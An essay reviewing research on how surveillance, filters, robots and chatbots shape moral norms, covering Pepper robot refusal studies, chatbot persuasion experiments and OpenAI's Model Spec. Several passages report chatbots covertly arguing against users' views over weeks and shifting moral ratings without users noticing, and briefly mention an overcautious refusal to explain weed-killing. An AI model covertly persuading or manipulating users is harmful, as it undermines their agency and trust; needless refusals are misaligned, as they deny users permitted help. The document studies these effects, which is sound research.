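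Participants' own moral judgements depended more on frequency for conventions, such as keeping quiet in a library, than for acts that harm someone. This fits Bicchieri's view that commitment to a moral norm doesn't depend on what others do. Surveillance might therefore influence what people consider good manners more than what they consider cruel.

Penney relies on an older experiment to argue that conformity can become sincere. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room with a stationary point of light, which appears to move, and asked how far it had moved. People gave varied answers when alone but converged in groups of three, and they kept to the group's answer when they were alone again. Penney takes this to mean that they had internalized the norm. The experiment is good evidence of a lasting change in private judgement, but the judgement was about a distance,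 which nobody had a prior opinion on or any reason to care about. The closest moral equivalent may be a question that is new to people, such as whether it is wrong to post a photograph of a stranger.

Perceived norms can have consequences even if private beliefs don't change. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020), in *Conditional punishment*, had 999 people play a prisoner's dilemma in which they could pay to punish a partner who defected. About half could vary the punishment according to how many people in an unconnected group had cooperated. On average, they punished more when cooperation was common in that group. The most responsive players took about 5 points from a defecting partner when almost nobody in the other group had cooperated and about 19 when almost everybody had. If the same holds for dissent, making it look rare could lead ordinary people to treat dissenters more harshly, which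 would give others who disagree another reason to keep quiet. However, the experiment measured behaviour, and people with unpopular opinions don't usually cost others money as defecting partners do.

### Whose silence it is

In *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, a reply to Penney, Levy (2022) objects that some people have much more to fear from surveillance than others, and that some cannot conform however hard they try. For example, a person wearing an ankle monitor stands out even when behaving exactly like everyone else.

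Surveillance does not always produce conformity, either. Levy describes research by the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who found that people who had been in contact with the criminal justice system were less likely to deal later with banks, employers, hospitals and schools, which keep formal records. They were no less involved in religious and volunteer groups, which mostly don't. If fear of records explains this, being watched drove them further from ordinary life. Levy's own research is on American truck drivers. Since 2017 the government has required them to install devices that log their hours, and many wrongly believed that the devices sent live data to the police. Some left the industry, and others tampered with the devices or found ways round them.

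Levy presents all this more as an extension of Penney's theory than a refutation, and Penney could reply that withdrawal is itself a chilling effect. But when some groups go quiet more than others, the mix of opinions on a forum changes, which affects what people perceive the norms to be. If everyone were equally likely to go quiet, the forum would have fewer posts but the same mix of opinions.

Suppose a forum has 50 members who feel safe from enforcement and 50 who don't. A new rule bothers 30 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second, so half of the forum objects to it. If 80 per cent of the first group give their opinion but only 20 per cent of the second do, readers see 50 opinions, of which 19 are objections, and opposition appears to be 38 per cent. Readers are judging the forum's norms mostly from the members who feel safe. A filter that often misreads one group's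 dialect could have this effect without anyone intending it.

Levy sees some hope because "normal" behaviour depends on what everybody does, so people can change it together. If everyone encrypts their messages, encryption stops looking suspicious. This works less well for opinions, because secure members can't supply the missing views. If all 50 secure members of this forum spoke up, apparent opposition would fall slightly, to 37 per cent. An anonymous poll that the other members trusted would come much closer to the true figure.

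## Robots and chatbots that object, advise or refuse

People on a filtered forum have to infer its norms from the posts that remain. A chatbot, or a robot that can speak, can state a rule, give reasons for it and adapt the explanation to the person who has just encountered it. The Valencia experiment suggested that people learn a norm from hearing it stated as well as from punishment. Enforcers that talk might therefore be better than cameras and filters at changing what people believe is right.

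### Refusing, advising and persuading

A chatbot that declines to write a cruel message enforces a rule. If the user asks whether sending the message would be wrong, the chatbot's answer is advice, which the user can ignore. A chatbot persuades when its operator has set it to win users over to a particular view, whether or not they wanted an opinion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

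Most of the evidence is about advice and persuasion. None of the studies described here measured chatbot users' moral judgements before and after a refusal. The closest are experiments in which people watched videos of robots.

### A robot that asks which one

Suppose someone tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot knows two people called Sean. Robots that could ask for clarification typically did so as soon as they detected an ambiguity, before checking whether the act was allowed, so this robot would ask which Sean. It might then refuse, but its question would already have suggested that it was willing to punch one of them, because people don't usually ask for details they don't need.

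Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested whether a robot's clarifying question changes what onlookers think is right. Their 58 American participants watched a video showing that a laboratory computer was running an experiment, then rated how morally permissible it would be for Pepper, a small humanoid robot, to knock over one of the computers. In a second video, half of them saw a person tell Pepper to knock over the computer, and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Everyone then repeated the ratings.

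At first, participants thought knocking over a computer was clearly wrong, rating it about 2 on average on a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7. After the question about which computer to knock over, their own ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than the other group's, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 1.6. They also became more likely to think the robot considered the act permissible. Jackson and Williams had found much the same in earlier studies in which people only read the dialogue.

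The two researchers acknowledge that the person's request, rather than the robot's reply, may have caused the change. A colleague who calmly asks a robot to knock over a computer might imply that the computer is broken or worthless. In that case, participants would have changed their belief about the computer and kept their principle about damaging property. No participant saw the robot object to the request, so the experiment can't show what effect an objection would have had.

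*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) dealt with part of this problem in a later experiment. All 80 participants saw the same request, in which someone alone in an office asked Pepper to steal the cash box. Pepper either asked which of two boxes to steal or replied that it could steal neither because stealing was forbidden. Participants who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible. The data were about 19 times as likely if the refusal lowered these ratings as if it made no difference.

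The request can't explain this gap, because it was the same for everyone. But participants gave no ratings beforehand, so either the refusal strengthened the norm against stealing or the question weakened it. Jackson and Williams accept that they can't tell which. The survey's wording raises another doubt, because participants judged whether it would be permissible for the robot to comply. Those who had just heard that stealing was forbidden to the robot may partly have been reporting its rules.

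### Rebukes that are too harsh or too mild

A robot can object gently or sternly. In Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), *Tact in Noncompliance*, 58 people watched Pepper teach two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet. In its mild reply, Pepper asked whether the student was sure about making such a request. Its stern reply to the wallet request was "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each participant saw both requests with both replies.

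Participants thought the stern reply was much too harsh for the request for a hint, and they liked the robot less after it. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild reply to the request about the wallet not harsh enough, but that reply did not make them like the robot less. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should err on the side of gentleness.

The tone of the reply did not meaningfully affect how permissible participants thought it would be for the robot to comply, or how serious they thought the offence was. Both ratings depended on what the student had asked for. The researchers suggest that their result differs from the earlier ones because neither reply implied that the robot was willing to comply. If that is right, a robot's objection does influence people's moral judgements, but making it sterner adds little. However, the experiment did not test a robot that failed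 to object, and participants who rated the same request twice may have wanted to be consistent.

Later work from the same laboratory has continued to look for the right tone. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, start from the view that people expect robots to respond in proportion to the offence. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response*, offer a simple formula for the moral benefit of a rebuke to each person who hears it:

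benefit = |S − B| − |S − C|

Here S is the offence's true seriousness, B is how serious the listener believes it to be, and C is the seriousness that the rebuke conveys. Suppose asking for a hint has a true seriousness of 3 out of 10 and a listener puts it at 1, an error of 2. A mild objection that conveys a 4 reduces the error to 1, a benefit of 1. A stern one that conveys an 8 increases the error to 5, a benefit of −3. The model adds up these benefits across everyone present, then subtracts the offender's embarrassment, which grows with the size of the audience.

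The calculation assumes that listeners adopt whatever seriousness the robot conveys, but in the Battleship experiment they did not. Wen and Williams call their model naive and list other things it leaves out, such as the possibility that a harsh rebuke teaches the offender more or comforts the victim. They also worry about robots "norm policing" and about governments misusing them for surveillance.

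Most chatbot refusals are seen only by the user who receives them. This spares the user public embarrassment, but it also means that nobody else learns from the refusal.

### Five minutes with a chatbot that argues

A chatbot can also keep arguing for a view. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. They read eight short descriptions of questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, and rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies.

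For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for a more lenient view if the first rating was above 5, a stricter one if it was below 5, and a randomly chosen side if it was exactly 5. For the other four acts, the chatbot talked about a neutral subject, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the acts again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so a third time about two weeks later.

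| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The same people appear in more than one row. Both kinds of argument shifted ratings significantly, and the shifts were still present after two weeks. Ratings did not change significantly between the second and third measurements, although the shifts look slightly larger at the third. These ratings measure personal moral belief, which few other studies of automated systems have followed for this long. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offender changed much less consistently.

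Regression to the mean could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence, because each participant's first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. Someone who gives an act an unusually low rating on a whim will tend to rate it higher next time, whatever happens in between. This effect would push low ratings up and high ratings down, as the chatbot tried to do. It would also move the low ratings more, because they started roughly twice as far from the average first rating of about 6 as the high ones did. The neutral conversations can't rule this out by themselves, because their average combines low and high ratings, whose movements would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out.

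Another weakness of the comparison is that participants talked about the act only when the chatbot was arguing. Some might have changed their rating after five minutes of discussing it with anyone. The researchers infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found both kinds of conversation equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still enjoy the conversation.

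The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's first judgement, and it never tried to make someone who already condemned an act condemn it more. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment that tried both weakening and strengthening people's views on political issues. Conversations designed to weaken views reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, while conversations designed to strengthen views had no detectable effect. If moral views behave similarly, a chatbot that objects to cruelty may have little effect on the many users who already disapprove of it.

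### Following advice without following the reasons

Landes and colleagues tested whether people who follow a chatbot's moral advice weigh its reasons or just defer to it. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what they thought should be done on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), so the answers are personal moral judgements.

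In the second study, 490 people first tried out a chatbot that gave either useful or ridiculous advice on other problems. The ridiculous version advised someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants trusted this version less. Both versions then gave the same sensible advice on the moral dilemma, and the ridiculous version changed people's answers about as much as the useful one. Among people who had used the useful version, altruistic advice moved answers about 6 points towards the altruistic option, and selfish advice moved them about 18 points the other way. People may have had less room to become more altruistic, since their first answers to these dilemmas already tended to be altruistic.

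The third study gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation followed only by a summary of the dilemma. Across these two versions, the average answer fell from 25 to 17. Absurd reasons raised it by about 7 points. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot as long as its advice seems good enough. They cite Krügel and others (2026), who also found that adding a justification to AI advice on a life-and-death dilemma made no difference.

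Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They put 18 dilemmas resembling the trolley problem to 165 people in Russia. Some answered on a video call after hearing other people, who were secretly working with the researchers, agree on an answer that most people would reject. Others heard such answers from what they thought was an AI system but was really a hidden operator playing recordings in a robotic voice. The "AI" gave only its answer in one version and added a sentence or two of moral philosophy in another. A control group answered alone.

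The supposed AI influenced people about as much as the human majority did when it gave reasons, and significantly less when it didn't. The exact sizes of these effects are hard to interpret. The researchers measured conformity as closeness to "predicted" answers, which they say they derived from the control group, but they also say they chose the scripted answers to contradict that group.

Participants answered each question aloud and also on a private form. In the group that faced a human majority, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often complied while privately disagreeing. Only 2.6 per cent differed among people who heard the AI give reasons, and 0.8 per cent among those who heard only its answers. Venerina and colleagues think that the AI with reasons changed participants' actual moral judgements. The matching answers fit that view, but participants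 wrote them down within moments of speaking, and the researchers did not check whether the judgements lasted. Participants also had little reason to lie to a machine. One asked "what is AI going to do to me?" and said that a crowd, by contrast, might judge you.

The two teams may disagree about the effect of giving reasons because their machines recommended different things. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder is a defensible choice, so recommending it without a reason raises no suspicion. In the Russian experiment, the AI's answers went against common moral opinion, and people who heard no explanation tended to attribute them to poor training, a suspicion that a reason could have removed. If so, a chatbot might not need to explain why it refuses an obviously cruel request, but it would need a good reason for a refusal that surprises the user. A silly reason, such as declining to explain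 how to kill weeds because killing is wrong, could be worse than none, because the user might then respect the chatbot's objections less.

People who change a judgement out of deference have not internalized the norm behind it. Someone who thinks an act is wrong because of a chatbot's advice may be unable to defend that judgement when another chatbot gives the opposite advice.

### Does it matter that a machine said it?

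People who receive a refusal from a chatbot usually know that no human wrote it. In Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time. They were less likely to agree with a judgement they believed an AI had produced, whoever the real author was. But in particularly difficult moral cases, they preferred the justifications that a language model had in fact written.

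This looks like a prejudice against machines, but finding an argument cold could also have led participants to guess that a machine wrote it. Participants tended to disagree with arguments that weighed costs against benefits, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected an AI to argue that way. Landes and colleagues, who found AI and human advice equally persuasive, avoided this problem by randomly assigning the label each participant saw.

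*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, an article from Stanford's business school, describes experiments on political messages in which people were more receptive to an opposing view if they thought it came from an AI. Knowing that a machine is talking therefore does not reliably stop people from taking its view seriously, whether or not a machine can condemn anyone.

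### Refusals met in passing

Participants in all of these experiments had agreed to consider a moral question, whereas people who run into a refusal are usually trying to do something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much that difference could matter. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

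Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate how much AI will change people's minds.

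A refusal resembles the covert arguments in that it is brief, can be ignored, and comes up only when the user happens to ask for something forbidden, but it is not hidden. Refusals should also have little effect if the covert arguments failed because people barely encountered them, but they might have more if the arguments failed because the chatbot had to disguise them. The experiment also concerned economic policy, and people may hold their views on that more or less firmly than their moral views.

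Other research on political persuasion suggests that brevity would limit a refusal's influence:

- In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. For one model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation remained after a month.
- *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models shifted people's opinions when researchers instructed them to argue for a side, but not when they merely gave information.
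- Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Much of its advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

A typical refusal is only a sentence or two long, so it makes little use of the extended argument that helps make chatbots persuasive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the strong persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, though such influence could be hard to detect from outside.

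A refusal's message also depends on its wording. A user who reads only that the chatbot can't help may conclude that the company fears a lawsuit. That belief concerns the company's rules and needn't affect what the user thinks is right. A refusal that explains how a prank could injure someone gives the user a fact to reason from. If the user then asks why the chatbot objects, the exchange can become the kind of open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points. However, people who want to argue with a refusal may be unusually hard to convince, since they already wanted the forbidden thing.

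Refusals may matter more for what they prevent. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot for a message that will humiliate a classmate, and the chatbot asks what tone to use. That response is close to what Pepper did with the computers, and it could make the act seem more acceptable. A plain refusal would avoid that. The benefit would be hard to see, because a user whose view the refusal kept from changing would look the same as one it hadn't influenced. To detect it, researchers would have to compare users who were refused with users whose chatbot complied or asked a follow-up question.

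This comparison is hard to arrange in a laboratory. Jackson and Williams used videos because they thought it unethical to make participants request something they believed immoral. A chatbot company could instead study requests that users already make. For borderline requests, where either helping or refusing would be defensible, it could randomly vary whether the chatbot helps, refuses without explanation or refuses with a reason. An independent survey could measure how wrong consenting users think various acts are, before the study and several weeks after it.

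## Would near-perfect enforcement weaken moral judgement or halt moral change?

If a chatbot refuses to write a cruel message, the user can still write it by hand, but some systems leave no alternative. A supermarket trolley whose wheels lock at the edge of the car park stops people from wheeling it home, whether or not they think taking it is wrong. If enforcement like this became common and nearly perfect, individuals might lose the ability to judge and restrain themselves, and societies might lose one of their ways of getting rid of bad rules. No society has yet lived under such enforcement, so the case for both predictions is mostly philosophical.

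### Virtue as something people practise

The argument about individuals has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People keep up their moral judgement and self-restraint by using them.
2. An enforcer that prevents wrongdoing, or always catches it, removes the occasions for using them.
3. So moral judgement and self-restraint weaken under such an enforcer.

Kerr (2010), in *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue*, makes this kind of argument about digital locks, software that controls how people use digital works. Whoever holds the key decides what everyone else can do, through what Kerr calls automated permissions. He argues that widespread, state-backed use of these locks would make people less able and less inclined to develop the practical wisdom that virtue requires. Practical wisdom is Aristotle's idea of the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, which people are supposed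 to gain through experience. Someone whose software blocks all copying never has to decide whether copying a film for a housebound friend would be unfair to its makers.

In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling*, the legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword (2019) use the term "technological management" for designing products or places, or automating processes, to force or rule out certain actions. A fine gives people a self-interested reason to obey, and a law can give them a moral one, but a locked wheel gives them neither. They worry about losing what they call rule-guided zones, where people have to answer for their conduct, because people develop their sense of what it is to do the right thing there.

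The philosopher Shannon Vallor imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens barely notice them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they can't explain why what they do is good. The example supports the claim that people who behave well without understanding why fall short of moral agency, even if their judgement never gets worse. Kerr predicts that judgement will get worse, but a thought experiment can't confirm that.

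The claim that enforcement removes the occasions for moral judgement fits prevention better than detection. A driver whose car can't exceed the limit has no decision to make, but one who passes a camera that never fails still has to resist the urge to speed, so she practises self-restraint. She gets less practice in judgement, because knowing she would be fined lets her decide without considering whether speeding would endanger anyone. After years of strict enforcement, she could have good self-control but little idea of why she should restrain herself.

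Beyleveld and Brownsword also suggest that people who had obeyed for moral reasons may stop seeing compliance as a moral requirement. They cite Gneezy and Rustichini's study of fines at day-care centres, but it measured only behaviour, and parents could still come late. It is therefore weak evidence about the effects of preventing violations. Beyleveld and Brownsword think that a community aware of the risk could, with some effort, keep its sense of obligation alive.

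### Two towns

Suppose two towns start out with equally honest residents. In Lockton, every object carries a tag that stops anyone but its owner from moving it, so nobody can steal. In Fairham, people can steal but think it is wrong, and a small police force catches some thieves. After thirty years, Lockton's tags fail, and in the same week Fairham's police go on strike. If judgement and self-restraint need practice, Lockton should now have more theft than Fairham.

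More theft in Lockton would not prove the argument, though. Lockton's residents have never needed to fit bolts or watch their bags, so a thief there finds easier targets. They also know less about one another's honesty. Suppose that in both towns 60 per cent of people would never steal, 10 per cent would steal whenever they could, and 30 per cent would hold back only if they thought most of their neighbours would. People in Fairham have spent thirty years seeing neighbours pass up chances to steal, so the 30 per cent hold back and only 10 per cent steal. In Lockton nobody has ever had a chance to steal, so residents' good behaviour is almost no evidence that they are sincere. If the 30 per cent assume the worst, 40 per cent of the town steals. Lockton would have four times as many thieves as Fairham, even though its residents were just as honest, because they perceived a different norm.

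Publishing the true figures could help to separate these explanations. If theft in Lockton then fell to Fairham's level, mistaken beliefs about neighbours probably caused the difference. If theft stayed high even after everyone had fitted bolts, and private surveys showed that people in Lockton had become less troubled by stealing than people in Fairham, the argument from practice would look much stronger.

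Age would matter too. Residents who grew up before the tags would have learned not to steal and might only be out of practice, while their children would never have had to resist the temptation. Recovering a skill is usually easier than learning it late, so the argument gives more reason to worry about people who grow up under perfect enforcement than about adults who move into it.

### Habits, and the rest of moral life

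After thirty years, Lockton's residents might go on not stealing out of habit, because it may not occur to them to take a neighbour's bicycle. In Gächter and colleagues' experiment, most participants waited at a red light that nobody enforced, perhaps partly from a habit they had formed on real roads. But people are free to cross on red on real roads, and it is less clear that they would form a habit of restraint if they were not free to break the rule. The comparison with speed cameras is discouraging, because Corbett and Simon's manipulators slowed down only while passing one. However, those drivers had not acquired a habit, which is different from losing judgement they once had.

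Most moral decisions also fall outside enforced rules. People in Lockton can't steal, but they still decide whether to keep promises, tell the truth and visit a sick parent. How much this helps depends on whether moral judgement is one general ability or many separate ones. If it is general, practice with promises maintains it for other decisions too. If people learn respect for property separately, that respect could weaken while the rest of their moral judgement stayed strong, but the loss would matter only if the tags failed or residents moved to a town without them.

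Kerr could answer that he is worried about locks everywhere, not just a few. The reply to him does get weaker as enforcement spreads, particularly into conversation, where filters and chatbots already respond to insults and cruel requests that people once had to judge for themselves.

Even so, prevention can be worth some loss of practice in moral judgement. Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss the 2017 attacks in which drivers ran down pedestrians on Westminster Bridge and London Bridge, and give concrete barriers as an example of technological management. Few people would object to the barriers because they deprive drivers of a chance to exercise moral restraint. Moral teaching after a crime comes too late for the victims, but a community that relies on prevention may never find out which of its members needed teaching. Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that neither approach is obviously better,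 and that communities should monitor the effects of their choice.

### Breaking a rule where others can see

The argument about societies is that unjust rules should last longer under automated enforcement. Some unjust rules fell partly because people broke them in public, which showed others that the rules had opponents and forced the authorities to defend them. An enforcer that prevents or hides violations takes away this kind of protest.

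Beyleveld and Brownsword illustrate the point by quoting the technology critic Evgeny Morozov on Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955. Morozov points out that the driver could not predict how many white passengers would board, so he moved the boundary between the sections as the bus filled up, and Parks happened to be sitting where the white section expanded. With sensors, facial recognition and a perfect seating plan, she would never have been in that seat, or even on the bus, and would have had no order to refuse. Beyleveld and Brownsword are generally open to technological management, but they suggest that in cases like this regulators should keep to rules that people can break.

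After Parks was arrested for her refusal, Black residents boycotted the city's buses for more than a year, and a lawsuit ended segregation on them. An automated seating system could not have stopped anyone from walking to work or going to court, but it might have prevented the arrest that set off the boycott.

Open defiance can also protect injustice. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep black pupils out of a high school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to integrate. An enforcer that made court orders impossible to defy would have helped the pupils. Whether less disobedience slows moral progress therefore depends on which rules the authorities enforce. People can easily remember the rule-breakers who were right and forget the others.

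The enforcer's design also affects whether people can protest a rule by openly breaking it. A speed camera doesn't stop drivers from speeding, so a campaigner could incur fines and publicise them. A filter that replaces a post with a deletion notice at least shows readers that someone broke the rule. A filter that hides posts silently leaves no trace, and Loddo, citing Brownsword, notes that people cannot contest regulation built into a device's hidden structures. People can still argue against a rule without breaking it, unless the enforcer also suppresses criticism of the rule.

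One step in this argument has experimental support. In Gächter and colleagues' experiment, seeing others cross on red weakened the perceived norm. But that experiment used a pointless rule about a drawn traffic light, so it is only weak evidence that an unjust norm would last decades longer.

### Rules that change overnight

Automated enforcement might instead make norms less stable. A legislature may need months to repeal a law, while an operator can rewrite a filter's rules overnight, as Meta showed when it loosened its speech rules in 2025. If people's sense of what is acceptable follows the enforcer's rules, it could shift whenever a company changes them.

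Both predictions could be true of the same rule. It might go unchallenged for years because nobody sees anyone break it, then disappear in a day when the operator drops it. Some influence over when the rule changes would shift from the public to the operator.

People may also see such rules as the operator's rather than society's. A passenger made to throw away a bottle of water at airport security does not conclude that carrying water is immoral. If users see a platform's rules the same way, rewriting those rules would change what they can post but not their moral beliefs. This reply is weaker against the argument from visible disobedience, because a filter that hides violations makes them look rare no matter who wrote the rule.

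### Six ways in which technology changes morality

An enforcer might also affect morality in ways other than removing temptation and hiding disobedience. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six mechanisms by which technology in general changes moral beliefs and practices. Each applies to at least some enforcers, although one of them, the creation of new relationships, is realistic only for chatbots and robots.

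| Mechanism | Example from automated enforcement |
|---|---|
| Changing people's options | An alcohol interlock stops a drunk driver from starting the car |
| Changing the cost of a choice | A speed camera makes speeding more expensive |
| Enabling new relationships | A user comes to care whether a chatbot approves of a request |
| Changing what people expect of one another | Forum members stop reproaching rude posters because they expect the filter to deal with them |
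| Shifting power | A platform's owner gains control over what users can say to one another |
| Changing how people perceive a situation | Drivers come to think that speeding begins at the speed where the camera flashes |

Danaher and Sætra, who use the interlock as an example, point out that a device that takes an option away from one person usually gives one to someone else. A court, for instance, can now order a driver to install an interlock.

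Danaher and Sætra discuss how effective contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from upwards of 85 per cent to less than 5 per cent. Sex outside marriage then became less risky, and what had been shameful became widely accepted. An automated enforcer might have the opposite effect by making forbidden practices riskier. Danaher and Sætra describe a girl in a strict religious community who could once have broken its norms privately among friends, but who now risks someone filming her on a phone and sharing the video. If fewer people dare to try a forbidden practice, fewer find out whether it does any harm. This could slow moral change even where nobody would have protested in public. Much else changed in the same decades as contraception, so the history suggests that moral beliefs can change when risks do, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

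Danaher and Sætra also argue that people need less trust in one another as monitoring approaches perfection. In Lockton, for example, nobody would have had any reason to trust or distrust a neighbour with a bicycle.

The account is conceptual, and it treats changes in both moral belief and behaviour as moral change. An enforcer can therefore trigger one of the mechanisms without persuading anyone.

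### One rulebook for many moral cultures

Facebook has well over a billion users, in countries that disagree about nudity, blasphemy and insults to officials, and its owner can apply a single rule to all of them. Apple used similar power in early 2010, when it removed sexually suggestive apps from iPhones. *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)* (2011) cites this as an example of digital design meant to prevent moral harm. People can compare the results of different rules when different places enforce them, but if one rule applied everywhere, they would have no place without it to compare.

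OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its AI models to behave, is a rulebook on this scale. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The *Model Spec* (2025) contains "red-line principles" for all deployments of OpenAI's models, such as never using them to facilitate acts of violence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these did not change in October. Many other rules are defaults that users or developers can override.

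OpenAI has tried to avoid imposing one morality on everyone. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training models to obey only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without demanding an ethical justification. The October version, which Mowshowitz quotes, also warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose".

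The red lines mostly cover acts that nearly every moral culture condemns, so applying them uniformly removes little moral variety. The defaults leave more room for disagreement. Helping a tobacco company without comment is a moral choice, and someone who thinks selling cigarettes is wrong may object. OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and that defaults are powerful. To help revise the document, it gathered views from over 1,000 people worldwide, which would be about one person per million for a service with a billion users.

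The October revision also shows how easily an operator can change its rules. According to Mowshowitz, the document no longer has a whole section telling the model to love humanity, and OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects to a level that users can override. OpenAI publishes the text, which makes such changes explicit, but it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post about every update, and most users will probably never notice an edit.

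The reach of such rulebooks and the speed of their revision are matters of fact. There is also some evidence that chatbots can change personal moral beliefs. Teng and colleagues found that people's beliefs shifted after a chatbot argued with them, and that the shifts lasted two weeks. But the prediction that a shared rulebook will make moral cultures more alike still rests only on argument. It assumes that people absorb a chatbot's values through ordinary use, whereas eight weeks of covert argument hardly moved opinions in Velez and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow its written rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), so the rules are an imperfect guide to what users encounter.

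A chatbot that followed the norms of each place would be less likely to spread one company's morality, but more likely to reinforce whatever people there already accepted, which in Montgomery in 1955 included segregation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms. The value of minimising harm could override a norm like segregation, but OpenAI would then have to decide which local norms were too harmful to follow, and its decision would again apply everywhere.
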